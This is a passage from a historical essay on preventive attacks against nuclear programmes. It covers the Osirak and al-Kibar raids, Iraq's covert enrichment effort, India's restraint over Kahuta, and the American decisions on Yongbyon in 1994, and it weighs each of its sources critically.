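American satellites had photographed the building, but the images did not reveal its purpose. The decisive evidence came in 2007, when Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official. They showed reactor parts that matched those of the reactor at Yongbyon. Israel shared the photographs with the Bush administration that spring.

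American intelligence officials were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had found no plant in Syria for separating its plutonium and so had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb it. Most of Bush's other advisers preferred to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it. Bush refused Olmert's request for an American strike. The debate was about law, evidence and diplomatic consequences, because the building would not have been difficult to bomb.

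Israel attacked the Syrian reactor on the night of 5–6 September 2007. Its military later said that it used eight aircraft, a mix of F-15s and F-16s, compared with the fourteen it had sent to Baghdad. As in the Baghdad raid, the risk of fallout was a reason to strike before the reactor started. Israeli officials gave the nearby Euphrates as one reason for this timing, according to CSIS.

Neither government said at the time what had happened. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land. According to Fuhrmann, it then bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its leaders hoped that President Bashar al-Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate without a public humiliation.

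The secrecy reduced the diplomatic damage that the attack did to Israel. In 1981 Israel had bombed a declared reactor under international inspection, and even the American ambassador to the United Nations condemned the attack. Syria could not protest with the same force over a reactor that it denied having, and few foreign leaders criticised Israel. If al-Kibar had been a declared research reactor with inspectors on site, the diplomatic consequences that worried Bush would have been more likely.

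### Iraq after Osirak

Within months, Saddam began replacing what he had lost. In 1979 he had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back to work on the nuclear programme, which Jafar eventually ran. According to the Iraqi memoirs that Reiter cites, Saddam told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and would build a bomb in secret. Jafar advised him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and learn to deceive the inspectors, who could then go on confirming that Osirak lay in ruins.

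Iraq's main effort shifted from plutonium to enriched uranium. It relied most on electromagnetic isotope separation. In this method, as the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* describes it, engineers give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them past powerful magnets. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a different path from the heavier uranium-238, so collectors can catch them separately. Repeating the process raises the enrichment, and Iraq designed its system to reach 93 percent. Work began at Tuwaitha in 1982. Iraq also tried gaseous diffusion there, in three large buildings, until mid-1987, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

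So the early research took place at the complex that Israel had bombed, protected mainly by secrecy about what went on inside the buildings. Iraq spread later work more widely. Reiter reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse industrial plants and to keep their heat from showing in reconnaissance images. They also learned to build walls that would blow away under a bomb and leave the frame standing for quick repair. These techniques were for hiding and rebuilding facilities above ground, whereas Iran later put facilities under rock. The common statement that Iraq's programme "went underground" after 1981 means that it became secret.

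Iraq did not give up on plutonium entirely. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraqi scientists began planning a secret reactor, Project 182. They meant to salvage heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the ruins. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq dropped it in 1988, at least partly because uranium enrichment needed the same resources.

The programme clearly grew a great deal after the raid, but the figures for its growth deserve little confidence. Reiter writes that it went from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He takes these figures from Jafar's memoir and from a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Jafar was in a position to know. Hamza is a weak witness, because Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional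 liar", and a former co-author concluded that he had exaggerated his experiences. The budget figures have no stated period, so they could be annual sums or totals. If correct, the figures mean that the number of scientists grew about 17 times and the budget 25 times, yet Reiter elsewhere describes the growth as roughly fifteenfold. *Operation Opera Redux*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, says that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase at Tuwaitha.

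In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, to examine what Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor had interrupted. She called Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the raid "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). She concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

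According to *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from October 2011, Iraq wanted Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need if it later acquired a reactor that was free of inspections and better at making plutonium. This would reconcile Saddam's 1975 boast with the reactor's poor design. It also means that the raid destroyed a reactor intended for training rather than for producing plutonium for bombs.

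### What the bombers missed in 1991

Iraq was still some way from a finished weapon when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make others and a plan for a secret plant of 1,000 machines. Jafar expected the 1,000 machines to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Construction of the electromagnetic separation facilities was further along, but they had not produced enough material for a weapon either.

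After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam's scientists began a crash programme to make one bomb from uranium that Iraq already had. They planned to use about 50 centrifuges to enrich 14 kilograms of 80-percent uranium to weapons grade, then add the 12 kilograms that France had shipped in 1980. Israel's raid had wrecked the reactor but left its fuel in Iraq. According to an undated American assessment written before the fuel arrived and now at the National Security Archive, Iraq could get bomb material before the mid-to-late 1980s only by diverting the French fuel or by obtaining material abroad. Destroying the reactor did not directly address either possibility, though it did stop further deliveries of fuel for it.

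The crash programme faced other obstacles. Iraqi scientists had not mastered producing the uranium gas that centrifuges need, or several parts of the weapon. The warhead design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 centimetres across, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Iraq said the missile wide enough to carry it would not have been ready until 1993.

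American planners began the air war against Iraq in January 1991 with two nuclear sites on their target list. They added more during the campaign, but United Nations inspectors eventually found over twenty. The bombing heavily damaged Tuwaitha, although many bombs missed. It left the enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah largely intact, and the United States attacked the plant in 1993. The weapons design centre at al-Atheer was also mostly undamaged, and inspectors demolished it in 1992.

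The Middle East Policy Council describes the electromagnetic programme as the biggest shock of the inspections. By September 1991 the inspectors had uncovered two industrial-scale plants for it, at Tarmiya and Sharqat, both in conspicuous buildings above ground, as well as the centrifuge work. The United States had complete control of the air, weeks to bomb and far more aircraft than Israel had sent ten years earlier, but its bombing did less to end Iraq's programme than inspectors with the right to enter buildings. Iraq had made the attack less effective by hiding and dispersing its work. The planners could easily have destroyed almost any of the buildings if they had known what it was.

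### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam had no nuclear weapon when he faced an American-led coalition in 1991. Israeli specialists were convinced in 1990 that, without the raid, Osirak would have given him enough plutonium for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Jeremy Tamsett made the fullest version of the argument in 2004, holding that the raid forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for enrichment, which proved too difficult to complete in time.

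The argument depends on whether Iraq could have taken plutonium from Osirak without foreigners noticing. By Reiter's account, making enough for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the reactor under an agreement with Iraq that ran until 1989, and they filed daily reports. Inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have run between visits. The diversion would also have used extra fuel, which only France could replace.

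The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman doubted that inspections would have held, pointing to the months in 1980 when Iraq shut the inspectors out. Other sceptics suggested that Iraq could have blinded the cameras with a wartime blackout or moved uranium between visits. Reiter replies that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreign technicians, so shutting out the IAEA would not have been enough. His answer is persuasive if France was willing to cut off the fuel. He cites France's earlier refusal to sell the gas-graphite reactor as evidence that it was, but France shipped weapons-grade uranium in 1980 when Iraq turned down the safer fuel. With a valuable contract at stake, France might have been slow to act on ambiguous evidence.

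Tamsett also assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. Even if Iraq had made enough plutonium, problems with explosive lenses, neutron initiators and missile delivery would have delayed a working weapon. Reiter observes that Iraqi scientists had still not solved these problems in 1991, after a decade of far greater effort.

Critics go further and say that the raid sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, predicted in 1981 that it would increase interest in nuclear weapons across the Arab world. In a 2006 essay, *The Osirak Fallacy*, he argued that there was no evidence the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb. In his notes, Reiter lists even Feldman among those who say that Saddam's commitment grew afterwards.

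Much of the evidence for this comes from Iraqi scientists who wrote or spoke long after the event, and some of them had reason to present their earlier work as harmless and blame Israel for what followed. Imad Khadduri, one of the physicists, claimed that the weapons programme began only after the raid. Reiter thought this was probably an overstatement. He also writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, which would contradict Khadduri, but Reiter's source is Hamza. Braut-Hegghammer's later research, which drew on a wider set of Iraqi sources, supports something close to Khadduri's view.

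Saddam might have expanded the programme in the 1980s even if Osirak had survived, because Iraq was also at war with Iran. The war began nine months before the raid and lasted until 1988, and Iran was a much larger neighbour whose revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb. Jafar's account of their conversation suggests that the raid mattered to Saddam, but we can't infer from it what he would have done a few years later without the raid.

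The claim that Israel's raid kept Iraq from having a nuclear weapon in 1991 looks weak. Osirak was a poor and closely watched source of plutonium, and weapon design would probably have delayed Iraq anyway. The claim that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb nearer is more plausible but also unproven, because the programme gained money and staff after the raid but took a slower technical route, which offset some of that gain. The war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed finally stopped the programme, but they resulted from Saddam's decision to invade, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981.

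### Why Syria did not follow Iraq

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. The attacks ranged from the raids on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water to Israel's strike on al-Kibar. It found that peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because aircraft often missed or planners did not know where the important facilities were, as in Iraq in 1991.

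Kreps and Fuhrmann also identify a dilemma for attackers. The strikes that successfully delayed a programme came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. Israel's strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar were both early in this sense, since neither reactor had started. Waiting would have strengthened Israel's legal case, but it would also have risked fallout and perhaps left more facilities to find.

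The sixteen attacks are weaker evidence than sixteen separate cases would be, because several hit the same plant or programme again and very few happened in peacetime. Outside full-scale wars, Fuhrmann's history includes only Israel's two raids and the strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998. Any finding about peacetime attacks therefore rests largely on Iraq and Syria, and the size of the delay depends on the same disputed question of what Iraq would have done if Osirak had survived.

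Syria's later record is very different from Iraq's, with no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor or turned to enrichment. The Belfer Center brief offers one explanation, which is that a state whose programme is just beginning may find that rebuilding costs too much or that nobody will sell it the technology again. A state that already knows how to make its own bomb material can recover faster, and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. Programmes between these two stages may or may not recover.

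Syria relied on North Korea for the reactor and had no large nuclear industry of its own. Iraq had oil money, a physicist who could lead the work and foreign companies willing to sell it equipment throughout the 1980s. The explanation fits both countries, but Braut-Hegghammer proposed it after both raids, so the two cases are not an independent test of it.

Syria also had less than four years between the raid and the start of its civil war in 2011. After that, Assad was fighting for his survival and lost control of the area around al-Kibar for years. Iraq's secret programme had run for almost a decade without producing a bomb. A Syrian government that meant to try again might have got no further than Iraq did with Project 182, and outsiders might never have known.

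## Why was Kahuta never bombed?

Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta was as exposed as the reactors that Israel bombed, and it was much closer to India, Pakistan's main enemy, than those reactors were to Israel. India and Pakistan had fought three wars since 1947. In June 1981, the month Israel destroyed Osirak, the Indian air force studied an attack on the plant. India never attacked it, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

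### A plant behind a stone wall

Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek a bomb after his country lost the 1971 war with India. Pakistan first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence watched that deal and largely ignored centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Meanwhile, A.Q. Khan's network was ordering centrifuge parts piece by piece from European firms. British customs officials noticed the purchases in 1978, the year France cancelled the reprocessing contract. India's leaders did not know about Khan's work until 1979, according to Yogesh Joshi, a scholar of Indian nuclear policy.

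By January 1979 the United States had satellite photographs of Kahuta. The American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, later recalled showing them to General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler. Zia called the American information "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let experts inspect any site, but his Foreign Ministry then refused the visit.

A Washington Post article, which the CIA attached to its *Staff Meeting Minutes of 27 August 1979*, describes a heavily guarded industrial plant going up behind an eight-foot stone wall, 23 miles (37 kilometres) from Islamabad. American officials expected it to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb within three to five years. In June 1979 Pakistani security men followed the French ambassador after he drove past the plant, and beat him severely. But the wall gave no protection from air attack, and photographs of the construction had already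 convinced American intelligence that the plant was for enrichment.

Kahuta lies less than 100 kilometres from the line that divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, a small fraction of the distance Israeli pilots flew to Osirak. The short distance made a raid easier, but Indian bombers heading for Kahuta would also be approaching Pakistan's capital, where commanders might take them for the start of a general war.

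Pakistan relied on air defence to protect Kahuta. The CIA reported work to improve the plant's defences against air strikes by April 1980. In 1981 the Indian diplomat J.N. Dixit told his country's embassies that French-designed Crotale surface-to-air missiles protected the plant, according to Neo Network's *Documents reveal how India tracked Pakistan's nuclear device*. Pakistan's first three F-16 fighters arrived in January 1983, according to Dawn's *A leaf from history*.

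### American talk of "far out" options

In March 1979 senior American officials met at the White House to discuss Pakistan's programme. The State Department's *Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* record the special envoy Gerard Smith telling them that export controls could slow the programme but not stop it. Henry Owen, a White House official, suggested that a small group look for "far out alternatives", and nobody objected. The published minutes omit some of his words on security grounds, so it is unclear what he had in mind.

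That August, The Washington Post reported that American officials had discussed covert action to disable the plant but dismissed it without serious consideration. Pakistan reacted angrily to a New York Times report that the U.S. government had contemplated such plans. In September, Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told a government advisory committee that Washington had no "preemptive plans" under "active consideration". He added that Israel was apparently considering military action.

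The declassified papers show that American officials looked for unusual options, but they do not show that anyone drew up a plan to bomb Kahuta. Covert action might not have worked. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, finds no single moment when a particular operation could have stopped Pakistan.

### Indian plans and the Israeli offer

Morarji Desai, India's prime minister, told the American ambassador in June 1979 that if Pakistan tested a bomb or was ready to, he would act at once "to smash it". The next month, a CIA analyst predicted that India would improve its military options, but that air strikes would become a serious possibility only if a Pakistani bomb was imminent or Pakistan gained "an invulnerable capability to stockpile" bomb material. The second condition implies that protecting this capability would make an attack more likely.

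In June 1981, after acquiring Jaguar strike aircraft, the Indian air force studied a possible raid on Kahuta. The scholar W.P.S. Sidhu first reported the study in 1996. According to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*, the study concluded that India could "attack and neutralise" the plant but would risk starting a full-blown war.

The evidence about what followed is much weaker. Fuhrmann writes that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy Kahuta with Israeli help in 1982 and 1984, as did her son and successor, Rajiv, in 1986–87. He says Indira approved a strike but called it off at the "last minute".

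The most detailed version comes from a 2007 book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarised. According to the book, Indian officers secretly visited Israel in February 1983 to buy electronic equipment for defeating Kahuta's air defences. Israel later offered to bomb the plant, flying from the Indian base at Jamnagar. Gandhi approved the operation in March 1984, then cancelled it after the CIA warned Zia. Dawn's summary cites no document or witness for these claims.

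Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, also recalled hearing of a joint plan, but said Gandhi did not approve it. MyInd's *‘Shame Indira didn’t approve’* quotes him as saying he never looked into it closely because it did not happen. Hungarian archives may hold better evidence of an Indian plan. The historian Sergey Radchenko says documents there show that Moscow told Hungarian officials about India's plans to attack Kahuta, according to True Haripur's *Radchenko says that documents in the Hungarian archives show that the Soviets* (2016), a blog's copy of a press article.

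| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American officials sought "far out" options in 1979 | Declassified minutes | Strong, but the options are unknown |
| Israel considered an attack in 1979 | Declassified American briefing | Moderate; second-hand |
| The Indian air force studied a raid in 1981 | Sidhu's research | Fairly strong |
| India and Israel planned a joint raid in 1983–84 | Journalists' book; Barlow's recollection | Weak |
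| Indira Gandhi approved a raid | Journalists' book; Fuhrmann's history | Weak; Barlow disagrees |

*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a CIA memorandum according to which Indian leaders believed by 1984 that Pakistan already had enough material for a bomb. The CIA itself estimated that Pakistan needed at least two more years. If the agency was right about what Indian leaders believed, the bomb looked imminent to them. That was one of the conditions under which the CIA had expected India to consider bombing, but India did not attack.

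### What held India back

Air defences probably made an attack look riskier. The reported buying trip to Israel, a month after the first F-16s reached Pakistan, suggests that the defences worried Indian planners. But the air force concluded in its 1981 study that India could destroy the plant, and Crotale missiles may already have been in place by then. If Gandhi did approve a raid in March 1984, she did so after the F-16s arrived. No published evidence shows an Indian leader rejecting an attack because the aircraft could not get through.

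Pakistan also threatened to retaliate against Indian nuclear sites. Levy and Scott-Clark report that Munir Khan, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met the Indian nuclear scientist Raja Ramanna in Vienna in the autumn of 1983. Khan warned him that Pakistan would attack Trombay, India's main nuclear research centre, if India hit Kahuta, and India put its plans on hold. Trombay's reactors stand on the edge of Bombay (now Mumbai), so an attack there would also have threatened the city.

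This is the most direct link anyone has claimed between a Pakistani threat and an Indian decision. The account of the conversation comes from the journalists' book, but the threat is believable. A CIA warning report of August 1984 predicted that Pakistan would respond to an Indian attack by striking Indian nuclear facilities, and Fuhrmann writes that Pakistani officials considered hitting such sites that year. It is less clear that the threat determined India's decision. According to the journalists' book, Gandhi approved an Israeli raid from Indian soil a few months later, although Pakistan would probably still have blamed India.

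Fear of a wider war is a better-supported explanation. According to Sidhu's account of the air force study, the planners thought a raid would succeed, and the risk of a wider war was the main objection to it. The CIA reached a similar view in August 1984, calling an Indian strike a "near-term possibility" that would probably lead to "full-scale war". India was the stronger country and might have won, but it would have had to fight a war on its border for the sake of destroying one plant. Pakistan could have rebuilt that plant, since its engineers had learned to copy at least some of the imported equipment. The study is evidence of what the air force feared, but it doesn't show what Gandhi told her cabinet.

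Fallout from Kahuta itself was a minor danger. A bombed enrichment plant would release mainly uranium gas, which is poisonous and corrosive but most dangerous nearby. A 1981 study by the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, found that bombing Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi could cause "heavy casualties" from thyroid cancer (described in National Security Archive, 2025). Those cancers would come from iodine-131, a fission product that centrifuges do not make. Fallout was a greater concern if a raid led to retaliation, because India and Pakistan each had reactors that the other could bomb.

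This also meant that India had no equivalent of Begin's deadline at Osirak. Indian leaders could postpone an attack, as they repeatedly did, without making a later one much more dangerous to people living near the plant.

The declassified record shows Washington warning Pakistan and not India, though American warnings to India might have persuaded Gandhi to stop. In September 1984 President Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to keep enrichment below 5 percent. Officials drafted talking points for the ambassador who would deliver the letter, which included a warning that it was "likely that at some point India will take military action". They also included an offer of American help to discourage or deter an attack if Pakistan moved towards accepting international safeguards on its plants. Burr notes that it is not known whether the ambassador made this offer.

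Levy and Scott-Clark claim that the State Department also warned India that "the US will be responsive if India persists". That warning would be much better evidence of pressure on Gandhi, but their book is the only source for it. Their dates are also hard to match with the documents. They place her approval in March 1984, but the CIA was still warning of a possible attack that August. She might have waited months before dropping the plan, or American analysts might not have known that she had dropped it.

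The war in Afghanistan explains American behaviour far better than Indian behaviour. The Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its enrichment programme, but tried to restore it after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. By 1985 the CIA was arguing that another cut-off would lead Zia to reduce his help in Afghanistan and speed up work on the bomb. That March the administration told Congress that it planned to sell Pakistan 500 Sidewinder missiles, which its F-16s could carry. Barlow says in The Jerusalem Post that Reagan would also have strongly opposed an Israeli strike because of the war.

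American officials did not want to lose Pakistan even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the war strengthened that preference. At the March 1979 meeting, David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, said Pakistan mattered for reasons beyond non-proliferation.

### The agreement of 1988

In the winter of 1986–87, Brasstacks, a huge Indian army exercise near the border, made Pakistan fear an invasion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Fuhrmann dates Rajiv Gandhi's interest in bombing Kahuta to the same period. On 31 December 1988, the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

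The agreement forbids each side to damage the other's nuclear facilities, or to encourage or take part in an attack on them, which would rule out lending Israel an air base. It covers enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and stores of radioactive material. Each country must send the other a list of its facilities and their locations every 1 January. The agreement took effect on 27 January 1991 and the first exchange followed on 1 January 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026).

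Governments have a reason to leave secret plants off the lists, because declaring one gives the enemy its coordinates. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each country has questioned whether the other's list is complete. India has also proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has refused.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and relations were still frozen when they exchanged lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row. India denied rumours that it had struck Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site linked to nuclear weapons, during the fighting, and no attack on a nuclear installation in either country has been confirmed. The 1988 agreement appears to have held, but both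 countries now have nuclear weapons, which give them a strong reason to leave these sites alone with or without a treaty.

### Protection, retaliation or politics?

Fear of retaliation best explains India's restraint. Its air force thought it could destroy Kahuta but worried about the war that would follow, and the CIA separately expected an attack to lead to war. Indian officials also worried about foreign condemnation, which probably added to their caution. For the United States, politics was decisive. Israel's choice is harder to explain, but its aircraft needed Indian bases in the reported joint plan, so India could stop the raid by withdrawing permission.

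Physical protection is the weakest explanation for why Kahuta was never bombed. Missiles and fighters would have raised India's losses, but the plant remained an easy target for any bomber that reached it. If Indian leaders thought that even a successful raid was not worth a war, putting Kahuta under a mountain would not have made it much safer. This judgement could still change if, for instance, Indian cabinet papers showed that Gandhi accepted the risk of war and gave up on a raid only when the F-16s arrived.

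## Did tunnels or the threat of retaliation protect North Korea?

India left Kahuta alone mainly because it feared the war that might follow. In 1994 American officials faced a similar choice over Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, where the reactor and the reprocessing plant stood above ground. They had a plan of attack they trusted, but they also held back. North Korea has since dug tunnels and tested nuclear weapons, but fear of retaliation has probably done much more than the tunnels to keep it safe.

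### The plan to bomb Yongbyon

In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, the retired CIA analyst Torrey Froscher (2019) traces American concern to April 1984. By then the CIA had realised that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon could make significant amounts of weapons-grade plutonium. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than the roughly 100 grams it declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites that might have settled the question, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

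In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor's spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for four to six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, ordered a plan to destroy the complex. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defence, said in an interview for Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* that his team studied each important building and worked out where a precision weapon would have to land to destroy it. The plan called for cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017).

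The reactor contained graphite, which can burn, and a fire could have carried radioactive material downwind, as one did at Chernobyl. In Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003), Carter writes that the planners were confident they could avoid this even if the reactor was running. They expected the bombs to collapse the building and entomb the plutonium. Because of fallout, Begin had treated the start-up of Osirak as a deadline for attacking it. If the American planners were right, they had no such deadline, but nobody has tested their claim.

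There was a deadline for a strike even though nobody was moving the reactor underground. An airstrike could bury the fuel rods while they were at Yongbyon, but any plutonium North Korea extracted from them "could be moved anywhere", as Carter and Perry wrote in *The Crisis Last Time* in The New York Times.

Perry later told Frontline that there was "no question" the attack "could be done". In a book with Carter, he wrote that it would need only a few days' notice and carry little or no risk of American casualties, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Time for a preemptive strike against North Korea*. Physical protection therefore cannot explain why the reactor survived.

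### Why Perry set the plan aside

Perry thought a strike would quite likely provoke North Korea into military action against South Korea, possibly an invasion. By Carter's account, North Korea had a million men near the border and thousands of artillery pieces trained on Seoul. Both men were sure the United States and South Korea would win a war, but they expected terrible losses.

The Pentagon estimated that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel would be killed or wounded in the first three months of a war. *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017) takes these figures from a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment reported a later Pentagon estimate of 300,000 to 500,000 American and South Korean military casualties in 90 days, and hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. Both estimates assume a full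 war, which a strike on Yongbyon might or might not have started.

South Korean officials seriously considered raiding Yongbyon themselves in 1991, according to Fuhrmann. But in April 1994 their defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out". At the same meeting, recorded in a cable published by the National Security Archive, Perry said that the United States would not start a war.

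Carter was more willing than Perry to risk a strike. He thought Washington could warn North Korea that attacking the South would end its regime, and that the remaining risk was "worth running" to keep it from getting the bomb. He admitted that nobody could promise the president that North Korea would not retaliate. His view suggests that the artillery had not ruled out a strike. Perry says he set the plan aside but never rejected it, and wanted to try everything else first.

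The first alternative was sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. Perry recalled in a 1999 briefing that the United States was "literally within a day" of imposing them in June 1994 (Nautilus Institute, *Perry Albright Press Briefing*, 2015). He was showing President Clinton options for reinforcing the troops in South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered to stop the programme at Yongbyon in return for a different type of reactor.

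### What the freeze covered

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply about 2,000 megawatts of light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

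The freeze lasted eight years. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that North Korea would otherwise have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. Yongbyon's exposure probably helped the deal work, since inspectors knew which buildings to watch and American bombers could still have reached them. But the agreement didn't provide for regular inspections for secret plants elsewhere, and North Korea was also pursuing enrichment. It had already extracted some plutonium in 1989, perhaps enough for one or two bombs, and nobody outside the country knew where that plutonium was.

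The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 over enrichment. By the end of June 2003, Froscher writes, North Korea had reprocessed the old fuel rods and recovered enough plutonium for four or five weapons. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

President George W. Bush let North Korea take the step that Perry had been prepared to risk war to prevent. His administration was preoccupied with Iraq, and it was also less clear where the fuel rods were. Carter warned in 2003 that North Korea might already have trucked them beyond the reach of inspectors or an airstrike.

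Fear of casualties may have mattered again. Lawrence Wilkerson, a former aide to Secretary of State Colin Powell, recalls detailed plans for attacking North Korea in this period. In The Diplomat's *How North Korea Deterred an American Invasion in 2002* (2024), he says an air force general changed his mind about the attack, citing 100,000 casualties, 30,000 of them in the first month. Wilkerson is remembering what others told him, so his account deserves less weight than Perry's account of his own decision.

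### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

During the freeze, American intelligence agencies searched for hidden plants outside Yongbyon. Satellite photographs had shown tunnelling at Kumchang-ri, in the north-west, as early as 1989. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, suspicion deepened when analysts learned that the military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was working there. The amount of excavated soil suggested a cavern large enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipeline nearby could have been part of a cooling system.

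In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, identified the site as a copy of the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. Other analysts were less sure. That August The New York Times reported a suspected reactor project under a mountain, and the Pentagon said the story was inaccurate, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea could soon make eight to ten weapons a year.

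North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the tunnels but accepted food aid instead. Froscher puts the aid at 400,000 tons and NTI at 600,000. In May 1999 a team of 14 spent two days going through the tunnels repeatedly, measuring and filming them. Most were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999).

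The American government concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a reactor like Yongbyon's and poorly designed for reprocessing. According to *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, North Korea could still have adapted them with "substantial modifications". A second visit in 2000 confirmed the findings.

The Defense Intelligence Agency was wrong about what was at Kumchang-ri, although it is impossible to tell everything the builders intended from an unfinished tunnel. If the United States had bombed the site in 1998, it would have risked a war to destroy empty tunnels. Froscher thinks the mistake came partly from a firm belief that North Korea would cheat, which made analysts more likely to find secret activity where there was none. The belief had some basis, since North Korea was trying to acquire centrifuge technology at about this time.

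In models of preventive war, secrecy raises suspicion, as it did at Kumchang-ri. The suspicion led to an inspection instead of an attack. The United States and North Korea still wanted to preserve the Agreed Framework, and a strike would have carried the same danger of war as in 1994. North Korea received compensation for giving access to the tunnel, but there is no sign that the tunnel's depth deterred anyone.

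### Which sites are underground?

The clearest example of nuclear tunnelling in North Korea is the test site at Punggye-ri, in the north-east, where the tunnels are mainly meant to contain nuclear explosions. *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* (Cho, 2025) reports that North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and that the IAEA judged in August 2025 that the country remained prepared for more. Bombing the tunnel entrances shut could delay further tests, but it would not affect North Korea's existing warheads or its supply of bomb material.

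North Korea's best-known enrichment plants are in surface buildings. In September 2024 the country published photographs of a centrifuge hall. The IAEA places the hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA chief says North Korea continues uranium enrichment at two sites* (2025). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it relies on satellite images and published material. An annex built at Kangson in 2024 apparently began operating in January 2026.

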